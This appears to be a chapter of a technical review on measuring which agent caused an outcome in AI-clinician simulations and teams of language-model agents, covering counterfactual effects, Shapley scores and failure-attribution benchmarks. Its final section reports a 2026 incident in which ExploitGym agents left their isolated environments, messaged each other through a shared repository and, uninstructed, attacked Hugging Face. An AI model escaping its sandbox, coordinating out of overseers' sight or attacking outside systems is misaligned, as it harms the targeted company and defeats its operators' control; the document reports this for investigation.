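### Explaining one recorded death

After a patient dies, we want to know about that particular patient, so we use the counterfactual version of the measure. Its original world is the recorded episode, whose outcome we know. The algorithm draws a set of random numbers consistent with the whole record, then uses them to rerun the episode twice. The first rerun uses the changed action and shows how the clinician responds. The second, the mixed world, uses the original action, the clinician's actions from the first rerun and the AI's recorded actions. The experiments used 100 repetitions of this procedure for each effect. If the patient died, the clinician-specific effect is the share of mixed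 worlds in which they survive.

Drawing the random numbers is the hard part, because the record doesn't show how the same patient would have responded to another treatment. Even a perfect trial gives only the survival rate for each treatment.

Suppose the patient in the invented example received C and died, as 80 in every 100 do. If E saves everyone C would save, it also saves 40 of the 80 who die under C, so this patient had a 50% chance of surviving with E. If E saves none of those C would save, it saves 60 of the 80, and the chance was 75%. Both possibilities fit the survival rates exactly. Because the clinician would have given V half the time, the total effect of recommending E is 75 points in the first case and 87.5 in the second. The clinician's part is 50 points in both, but only because V always works.

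The average version has a similar problem if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The clinician's later actions depend on how the patient responds to the alternative treatment, while the outcome depends on how the same patient responds to the original one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that observed data are not enough, in general, to determine the effect, and add that experimental data would not help.

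To get a single answer, they assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a larger random number never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a patient's luck is a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient survives under C if it is above 0.8 and under E if it is above 0.4. A patient who died under C had a number below 0.8, so E would have saved them with probability $0.4/0.8=50\%$. The assumption excludes patients whom C would save and E would not.

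The paper proves that this assumption lets us compute the counterfactual effect from the record and the ordinary probabilities, if we know the right order. It also proves that every multi-agent decision process of this kind has a model that satisfies the assumption. The assumption is therefore widely applicable, but we can never use trajectories to show that it is false.

### How much the answer depends on the assumption

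The order makes no difference with two possible outcomes, but it can matter a great deal with three or more. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example with states 0, 1 and 2. From state 0, a process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 40% and to state 2 with probability 60%. We see it move from state 0 to state 1, and ask where it would have gone if it had started in state 1.

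The table below gives their results, followed by the answers that noise monotonicity gives for the same example.

| Assumption about the noise | Chance of moving to state 0 |
|---|---|
| None | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Gumbel-max model, a common choice | 35% |
| The two assumptions that Lally and colleagues adopt | 40% |
| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 1, 2 | 25% |
| Noise monotonicity, order 1, 0, 2 | 100% |
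| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 2, 1 | 0% |

All six rows are consistent with the same transition probabilities, so a researcher who picks an order without knowing how the system works could get almost any answer.

Lally and colleagues prefer to calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. That range is often too wide to be useful, especially over many steps, so they add two assumptions. The first is that the outcome changes only if some alternative has become more likely relative to the observed outcome. The second is that observing an outcome never lowers its probability in the counterfactual, and never raises the probability of outcomes that could have happened but did not.

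*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in the transition probabilities, which researchers usually estimate from limited data. A changed dose might prevent a patient's death under the best estimate but not under another estimate that the data also support.

### The Graph and Sepsis experiments

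Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their measure in two environments. In one, called Graph, six agents start at one node and move through columns of three nodes each. They succeed if exactly two agents reach each of the three final nodes. The agents share a rule for spreading out, but each sometimes moves at random, with a probability that ranges from 5% for agent 1 to 30% for agent 6.

The researchers built Graph to satisfy noise monotonicity so they could calculate the correct effects. From 500 failed episodes, they selected 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points. They then measured the effects passing through 31 combinations of agents.

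The estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed probabilities of random moves were off by up to 5 percentage points, but assuming the wrong order for the moves up, down and straight could cause large errors. Reversing the correct order caused relatively little error, which the researchers found interesting. This is to be expected, because reversing an order and replacing each random number $u$ with $1-u$ gives exactly the same model. Any remaining error presumably came from sampling.

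In Sepsis, the patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether they have diabetes. The eight treatments combine antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The researchers trained the AI on a version of the simulator that made antibiotics more effective and vasopressors less effective than they really were, to give the clinician a reason to disagree. A *trust* setting, the same for every patient state, determined how often the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation.

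The researchers generated 100 failed episodes for each level of the clinician's trust in the AI and selected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. As trust increased, less of the effect of the AI's actions passed through the clinician. At full trust, when the clinician never overrode the AI, the effect through the clinician correctly fell to zero, but the path-specific effect was still positive.

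With trust at 0.6, the clinician-specific effect exceeded 75 points for nearly 40% of the selected AI actions. A recommendation can therefore appear decisive mainly because of how the clinician would have responded to it. The selected actions all had very large total effects, so this percentage does not describe ordinary recommendations.

They suggest the measure could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. But a clinician who ignores the AI and would have treated the patient the same way in both worlds also has an effect of zero, so a low score alone is not evidence of trust.

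The true causal model for Sepsis is unknown, because the simulator specifies only transition probabilities. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and found the same trends. This supports the averages over thousands of actions, but all of those models assumed noise monotonicity. Results for individual episodes may be less stable. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes (2024)* describes the Sepsis simulator as so random that the same action may have widely different outcomes, so much depends on the assumption about noise.

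### Dividing the whole effect between agents and states

The clinician-specific effect leaves the rest of the total unexplained. In later work, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect between agents and the environment. They use a mixed world in which all the agents' later actions come from the changed world. If $Y$ is the expected outcome in each world,

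$$Y_{\text{changed}}-Y_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{\left(Y_{\text{mixed}}-Y_{\text{original}}\right)}_{\text{through agents}}+\underbrace{\left(Y_{\text{changed}}-Y_{\text{mixed}}\right)}_{\text{through states}}.$$

The two parts always sum to the total effect, because the outcome in the mixed world cancels when they are added. In the invented example they are 40 and 20 points. The paper calls the state part, with its sign reversed, the *reverse state-specific effect*.

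In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead, it would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The published figures imply the following division:

| Route | Points | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the patient's state | 44.6 | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | about 22 | 26.5% |
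| The clinician's own later actions | about 16 | 19.1% |

The agents' part, 45.6% of the effect, includes later actions by the agent whose choice we changed, so only about a quarter of the effect came from the clinician's influence on the AI. The AI may have changed its recommendations simply because it saw a patient in a different condition. The table divides responsibility for the outcome but does not show whether the AI was responding to the clinician or to the patient.

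Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might receive 73.5% of the blame, all but the AI's share. This relies on a moral view about which consequences a person should foresee, and on the formula's convention of always adding the agents' responses before the direct change.

If we reverse that order in the invented example, the switch from C to E adds 40 points first and the clinician's response then adds 20, so the clinician's share of the effect falls from two thirds to one third. Both divisions are valid, and they agree only when the two parts don't interact. The researchers avoid this problem when dividing the agents' part among individual agents by using Shapley values, which average over all orders. Averaging the same way in the invented example would give the clinician and the patient's state 30 points each.

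### When an adviser gets no credit

The researchers also tested the decomposition in a grid world where a language model, the *planner*, instructs two actors to collect and deliver coloured objects. Coloured cells impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour. In the recorded run, both actors delivered pink objects. When the researchers forced actor 2 to pick up a green object in reruns, the planner sent that actor to the green delivery point. In one sampled rerun, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0.

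In the mixed world, actor 2 takes the new route but incurs penalties as if it were still carrying the pink object. The penalty for each of the route's four green cells then averages 40 instead of 10, so actor 2 loses about 120 more than in the changed world. The agents' part is therefore negative and the state part positive, although the total effect is a small gain. Because the parts have opposite signs, it would make little sense to express them as percentages of the total.

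Actor 2 received all the credit for the agents' part of the effect. Actor 1's score of zero makes sense because it behaved the same way in both runs. The planner also scored zero, even though it had told actor 2 where to go. The planner's instructions don't affect the grid directly, and actor 2's movements, copied from the changed world, already include its response to those instructions. An agent that only advises others can therefore greatly influence them without receiving any credit.

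The researchers also changed the planner's instruction instead of actor 2's choice. Actor 2 picked up the same green object and the total effect was the same, but now all of it passed through the agents and none through the state. How much of an outcome we attribute to the environment can therefore depend on which action in a chain we change.

### Scoring states, and the cost of computing

The method divides the state part of the effect among time steps. Each step's share is proportional to how much knowing the random numbers at that step reduces uncertainty about the state part. In the sepsis case, knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 removed nearly all the uncertainty.

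In the grid world, the four steps at which actor 2 crossed coloured cells received all the credit, with earlier steps receiving more than later ones, even though every green cell had the same average penalty. The scores differed because some penalties were less predictable than others. The scores therefore measure how much each step matters for predicting the effect, not how much it contributed to it. If the penalties had been fixed, this method could not have divided the effect among the steps.

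A larger test used 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed sepsis episodes. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI often did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up. The clinician's share again fell to zero as trust increased. The researchers examined the state part in detail for 437 actions, and for most of these only a few states had substantial scores.

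These calculations are practical for small systems. The original experiments took about 2.5 hours for Graph and 7.5 hours for Sepsis on a machine with 48 processor cores. Exact Shapley values are impractical here too when there are many agents, because every subset of agents needs its own mixed world. For $n$ agents, an approximation whose values still sum to the total effect needs a number of evaluations that grows only as $n(\log n)^2$. Scoring the states takes one calculation per time step, but grouping neighbouring steps saves time.

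In the grid world, the language model accounted for more than 90% of the time needed to sample a counterfactual run. The mixed worlds add little time, because all the agents' later actions are already fixed and only the environment has to run again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of language-model teams, treats agent-specific effects as a theoretical foundation for finding out why such teams fail. To calculate these effects for such teams, researchers would need an environment they can restart and a defensible model of the randomness in each agent's choices.

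## Teams of language-model agents: which agent mattered

Language-model agents work together by exchanging text. One agent might plan a task while a second searches the web and a third writes code. The software that runs them can record every message, whereas researchers who study fish or drivers never get an exact copy of what one individual received from another. Researchers who study language-model agents can also rerun the same task with one agent removed or changed.

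Agents can also influence each other through the files they leave behind, so a mistake can spread through the code even if no message mentions it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when the agents had to work with the code left by earlier fixes.

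Jaques and colleagues measured how one agent's action changed another agent's next move, whereas researchers who study language-model teams usually want to know which agent determined the team's result. For example, if five agents attempt a task separately and the team needs only one correct answer, the agent that finds it determines the result without influencing the others.

### Four ways to alter an agent

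In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent has no single importance score. Its score depends on what researchers measure, how they alter the agent, and which other agents they alter at the same time. They write the score of agent $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_i(S)\bigl[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group of agents that the researchers have already altered, and $\nu(S)$ is the team's average result with that group altered. Leave-one-out puts all the weight $w_i$ on the case where nobody else has changed, and the Shapley value spreads it over all possible groups. If removing an agent lowers the team's success rate by 20 points, its removal score is −20. A positive score means that the team does better without the agent.

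The researchers compared four changes. They removed an agent, had a judge model assess the team as if that agent were absent, gave the agent a different language model, or gave it a better prompt. Agents normally ran on GPT-5.4, and the replacement model was GPT-OSS-120B. An automatic optimiser wrote the better prompts using 100 separate examples.

They tested these alterations on four benchmarks. PlanCraft involves planning in a world based on Minecraft, WorkBench consists of office tasks, BrowseComp-Plus requires research in a collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five specialised agents, arranged in one of four structures:

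- In an *independent* team, the agents don't communicate, and the team returns the first successful attempt.
- In a *decentralised* team, every agent shares its findings with all the others between rounds.
- In a *centralised* team, an additional agent called the orchestrator hands out subtasks and writes the final answer.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

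The type of alteration changed how credit was spread across the team. The table shows how evenly it was spread on PlanCraft, from 0 when a single agent accounts for the whole effect to 1 when all agents have equal effects. The last column gives the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) used to calculate the scores.

| Alteration | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid | Tokens |
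|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the agent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.17 million |
| Imagining its removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 million |
| Replacing its model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.51 million |
| Improving its prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 8.13 million |

In a centralised team, measuring agents' contributions by removing them gives most of the credit to the orchestrator, because the team can hardly work without it. This shows that some agent has to do the orchestrator's job, but it doesn't show that this agent does it well. If researchers change the orchestrator's model instead, the job still gets done, and the score measures how much the choice of model matters. Some earlier studies gave a score of zero to a team that could no longer run. Lu and colleagues point out that this confuses an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the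 system running.

Anyone who uses the scores to improve a team therefore has to compute them with the same kind of change they plan to make. An existing method ranks agents by their removal scores and improves the prompts of the top-ranked agents. When it improved one agent per team, average success across the benchmarks was 44.2%. Choosing the agent by testing the effects of better prompts gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values.

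Removal scores can identify agents that worsen the team's performance. On WorkBench, removing the agent with the highest score raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. The researchers ranked the agents on 100 tasks and measured the improvement on 200 others, so they avoided the hindsight that made the "only helpful agents" forecasts look better than they were in the traffic study by Jost and colleagues. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, removing even one agent worsened the team's performance.

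Changing more agents' prompts didn't reliably help either. On PlanCraft, teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when three agents had optimised prompts and 41.5% when all of them did. The optimiser had written the prompts together, so one explanation is that some prompts made their agents worse.

### Asking a judge model instead of removing the agent

A judge model reads about the team and estimates how well it would have done without a given agent. This uses about a fifth of the tokens needed to actually remove the agent and rerun the team. Lu and colleagues checked these estimates against real runs for every possible group of agents.

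The judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual PlanCraft cases, mostly because they expected the smaller team to succeed when it failed. The next table shows how well two judges predicted the groups' success rates. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a judge that predicts the true average every time. The rank correlation measures only whether the judge put the groups in the right order.

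| Team structure | $R^2$: GPT-5-mini | $R^2$: GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation: GPT-5-mini | Rank correlation: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 | −17.90 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Decentralised | 0.78 | −10.21 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Centralised | −15.61 | −39.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid | −2.16 | −7.79 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

An $R^2$ as low as −39 is easy to produce. Suppose three groups succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of tasks, and a judge predicts 70%, 80% and 90%. The judge ranks the groups correctly, so the rank correlation is 1. But each prediction is 60 points too high, so the squared errors add up to $3\times 60^2=10{,}800$, while the squared differences between the true rates and their average add up to only $10^2+0+10^2=200$. That gives $R^2=1-10{,}800/200=-53$.

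In centralised teams, the judges made roughly this kind of error. They ranked the groups fairly well but greatly overestimated how well the groups would do. The obvious difference between groups with and without an orchestrator may explain part of the ranking's accuracy. In hybrid teams, even the ranking was no better than chance.

The newer and more capable GPT-5.4 was a worse judge than GPT-5-mini in all four structures, as measured by $R^2$. Standard techniques for improving judge models didn't consistently help. The judge's scores are therefore a poor substitute for removal, at least on these tasks.

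### When leave-one-out is enough

Calculating Shapley values for a team of five requires 32 versions of the team, since each agent can be either altered or unaltered. Leave-one-out needs only six versions, the original team and five with one altered agent each. Methods that test many groups used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out.

Leave-one-out and Shapley scores also ranked the agents similarly, with an average rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the alteration. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because both methods will rank an indispensable agent as the most important. When the researchers kept that agent unaltered and compared the rest, the correlation dropped by 0.11 on average.

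Leave-one-out's weakness with duplicate agents appeared in a real team on WorkBench. Two agents had the same job of handling customer records and email, so removing either barely reduced the team's performance. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero, while the Shapley value credited them for what they contributed to smaller groups. The rank correlation on this benchmark was only 0.10 to 0.50.

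The near-zero scores are still useful to someone who wants to save money by dropping one agent, as long as they don't drop both duplicates.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

The choice of measure can change the agents' ranking as much as the choice of alteration. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that imitates a medical consultation. They swapped GPT-5-mini for Qwen 3.5 27B in one agent at a time, then measured the team's accuracy on diagnosis exam questions and its score on medical ethics questions.

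Replacing the Specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any agent. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and ethics by 0.08. The researchers describe the two rankings as almost completely reversed. The Safety Reviewer is an exception, since its original model helped with both. A change of 0.01 in accuracy is only one question in a hundred.

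They then replaced the models of the Specialist, the Triage agent and the reviewer that checks the others' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the three agents that looked best to remove, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. So a low score for an agent's model doesn't mean the team would be better off without the agent, because the role may be useful even if another model would fill it better.

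All these scores are averages over many tasks. They can identify an agent that usually matters, but an engineer looking at one failed run wants to know what went wrong in that run.

### Finding the mistake in a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test for language models. Given the log of a failed run, a model has to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made its mistake. The dataset, *Who&When*, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-crafted team with an orchestrator and specialists for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

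The right answer is the earliest *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. For a failed run, the answer is

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z\bigl(\tau^{(i,t)}\bigr)=0.$$

Three experts applied this counterfactual definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, without running the counterfactuals. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion.

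The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the investigator. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table averages their results for GPT-4o with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent: generated teams | Agent: Magentic-One | Step: generated teams | Step: Magentic-One |
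|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent (53.5%), while going step by step was best for identifying the step (14.2%). The latter is only 2.6 percentage points better than random guessing, which would get 11.6% of the steps right on the same average. Accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero for the longest of Magentic-One's logs, which can run to 130 steps.

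Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods are more useful for overall statistics. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures. That could help an engineer decide what to fix first, but the engineer would also need to know how many steps each agent took. An agent that takes most of the steps will probably make most of the mistakes even if it is no more error-prone than the rest.

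Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem with data on attacks against agents. About 85% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but about 85% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that this route was more dangerous. After adjusting for other differences between the tasks, they couldn't show that the route affected whether attacks succeeded.

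### Scores in 2026

Accuracy on the step has improved a lot since then. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, compared their own method with more than a dozen others, and theirs came out best on both parts of Who&When:

| Method | Step: generated teams | Step: Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the log | 39.8% | 24.1% |
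| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast feeds the log to Qwen3.5-27B and records the model's internal activity at each step, rather than prompting it for a judgment. The record includes how far this activity departs from the average for successful runs. A smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then uses the record to rank the steps.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at attributing failures when simply prompted for an answer. On the generated teams, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion.

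Scores on newer benchmarks vary widely. ReCast identified 35.7% and 27.0% of the steps on two parts of TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), but 91.4% on Who&When Pro. The runs in Who&When Pro were replayed up to a chosen step, where one error was inserted, so the error's location is known without an annotator. However, ReCast had trained on other examples from Who&When Pro, and random guessing was right 26% of the time. Finding one inserted error may also be easier than analysing a run in which several agents made their own mistakes.

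### Does a failure have one responsible agent?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One failures in Who&When and considered the correct answer uncertain in 14 of them. In nine, the team had made several separate attempts within one run, each with its own plan and its own mistakes. In five, the trouble lay in the coordination between agents. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

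In one run, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent should have reported this but clicked on something unrelated instead. Both agents made a mistake, so an explanation that blames only one is incomplete.

The uncertain labels also distort the scores. On the 14 uncertain cases, GPT-4o matched the annotators' step 24% of the time and GPT-5 only 7%. On the other 15, GPT-4o matched it 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a better investigator can score worse when the label is uncertain.

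The definition gives a single answer only because it includes a rule for ties. Suppose one agent reports a wrong figure and a second agent, assigned to check it, approves it. Correcting either mistake would have made the run succeed, so both are decisive. The rule selects the first agent because it acted earlier. That is a reasonable convention for a benchmark, but an engineer might prefer to fix the checker, which could catch other errors too.

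Two unrelated mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose one agent misreads a date, a second agent later miscalculates a price, and either mistake alone would spoil the answer. Correcting only one mistake still leaves a failed run, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later steps are also corrected, which makes the earlier mistake decisive. Jin and colleagues instead define the corrected run as a rerun from the corrected step. Whether the misread date is decisive then depends on whether the second agent repeats its mistake.

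*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that a failure has a single culprit. In its benchmark, which combines the views of several annotators, a model has to identify the steps that contributed to the failure, give the reason for each, and say what the agent should have done. This better describes cases like the wrong figure and the careless checker. But the list still comes from reading the log, and a reader can mistake something that accompanied a failure for its cause.

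### Testing a suspected cause

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", tests suspected mistakes in a failed run by intervening. A language model first divides the run into separate attempts and suggests a mistake in each. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan, or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent, at the point of the suspected mistake. The system restores the run to that point, makes the change and lets the team continue. Ma and colleagues did this three times for each suspected mistake, because language models don't behave the same way every time.

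They counted a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. If fewer did, they checked whether the agents had followed the new instruction in at least two runs. If so, the suspicion was partly confirmed when those runs got noticeably further than before, and refuted when they didn't. All other cases were inconclusive.

| Failed tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
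|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The refuted suspicions are a good reason to run the test. In one case, the investigator blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a data file. But the agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. An investigator that only read the log would have reported a plausible but false cause.

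The inconclusive cases often resulted from limitations in the agents' tools. In one case, the browsing agent received an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the previously inconclusive cases.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the suspected mistake caused the failure. The investigator writes its new instruction after reading the whole log, so the instruction may help the team get around a problem that began elsewhere. DoVer also changes only what the orchestrator writes. If a better instruction helps a careless browsing agent succeed, the original fault could still lie with either the orchestrator or the browsing agent. The repair does show that the new instruction could have prevented the failure, which may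 be all an engineer needs to know.

A refutation can also be wrong. In the example of the date and the price, correcting the date would leave the final answer wrong, so DoVer would count the date error, a real mistake, as refuted unless the new run passed more of the intermediate goals.

Another difficulty is that a failed team may succeed by luck on its next try. Researchers need to know how often that happens, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a control run without edits. They also recommend measuring how faithfully a restored run reproduces the original, and found no such measurement in DoVer or any similar method.

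In their own test, the researchers saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, the copies matched the original run at every point.

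This test shows that comparing restored copies with each other isn't a sufficient check. It doesn't show that published results are wrong, because no language model took part and the differences never changed the final grade. When models run on a company's servers, researchers may be unable to fix the random numbers. They can then measure how an edit changes the chance of success over many runs, but not how the original run would have gone with the edit and the same random numbers.

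### Influence within a discussion

In teams whose agents discuss a question until they agree on an answer, researchers do ask which agent influenced the others. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group.

Each agent $i$ starts with a belief $s_i$, which gives a probability for every possible answer. In each round, its new belief is a mixture of its original belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the others:

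$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}b_j(t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is agent $i$'s stubbornness, or how strongly it holds to its first opinion. The weight it gives to its current opinion is $\alpha_i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to agent $j$. If the discussion goes on long enough, the group's average opinion settles at a weighted average of the agents' first opinions. An agent's influence is the weight of its first opinion in that weighted average.

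Take two agents that listen only to each other, with $\alpha=0$ for both. Agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.8 and agent 2 of 0.2. Their beliefs settle where

$$b_1=0.8\,s_1+0.2\,b_2,\qquad b_2=0.2\,s_2+0.8\,b_1.$$

Solving these gives $b_1\approx 0.95\,s_1+0.05\,s_2$ and $b_2\approx 0.76\,s_1+0.24\,s_2$. Averaging $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives agent 1's first opinion a weight of 0.86 and agent 2's a weight of 0.14. If agent 1 began 90% sure of an answer and agent 2 began 30% sure, the group's average ends up at about 81%.

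The researchers had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and every agent could read all the others. They used three language models and gave the agents different roles, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student. They then fitted the model to the agents' recorded beliefs. The fit was close, and the weights varied from question to question, so the same agent could lead on one question and follow on another.

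Agents usually reached a consensus, and one or two of them tended to determine it. The best predictors of which agents would lead were their confidence and whether they were right. An agent is confident if it puts most of its probability on one answer. Confidence relative to the other agents mattered most, so a moderately confident agent could dominate a group of unsure agents. In one example, the most confident agent was right and persuaded a majority that had started out wrong.

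A classifier that used these measures could predict with about 90% accuracy whether an agent would become the most influential. Always answering "no" would already be right 80% of the time, because only one agent in five can be the most influential.

Bause and colleagues also found that stubborn agents were the most influential, but the model more or less guarantees this. In the two-agent example, the agents give each other full attention, and agent 1 dominates only because it is more stubborn. If agent 2's stubbornness were zero, its first opinion would have no influence, and both agents would end up with agent 1's view. The more interesting finding is that confident agents were more stubborn, whether or not they agreed with the majority.

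It is harder to say whether confidence causes influence. Confident agents are often right, and the others might have reached the right answer anyway by thinking about the question again. The question is then a common cause of the agreement, as the apple was when two agents both turned left. The roles provide somewhat better evidence, because the researchers assigned them and some were more influential than others. But a role can change an agent's answers as well as how it presents them.

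A test of *conformity*, which means adopting a view because others hold it, has to keep a message's content the same and change only who appears to support it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a controlled experiment that comes close. Chen and colleagues took a wrong claim from mathematical or logical reasoning and changed only its label, so that it appeared to come from the model itself, a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out the error when the claim didn't appear to be their own.

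Since the wording was identical, the label must have caused the difference. The models were therefore more critical of others than of themselves. This is the opposite of conformity and would help explain why agents stick to their first opinions. However, the experiment presented one claim at a time, and a model that readily corrects a single source might still give in to four agents that repeat the same mistake.

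## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: who influenced whom among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of language-model agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated computing environment. Without instructions from OpenAI, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 700 of those went on, also uninstructed, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

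The agents may have attacked because other agents did, or because they were near-identical models in the same situation. The best evidence on this comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had detailed records of what the agents wrote and did, but couldn't rerun the events with anything changed.

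An agent started the main message board on the evening of July 8 to ask for help with its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 10, one agent posted login credentials for Hugging Face that it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way into part of the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

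### Reconstructing who wrote to whom

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the messages related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board. To check the new set, the investigators had an AI model trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to their writers. The model found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the probable writer of six more.

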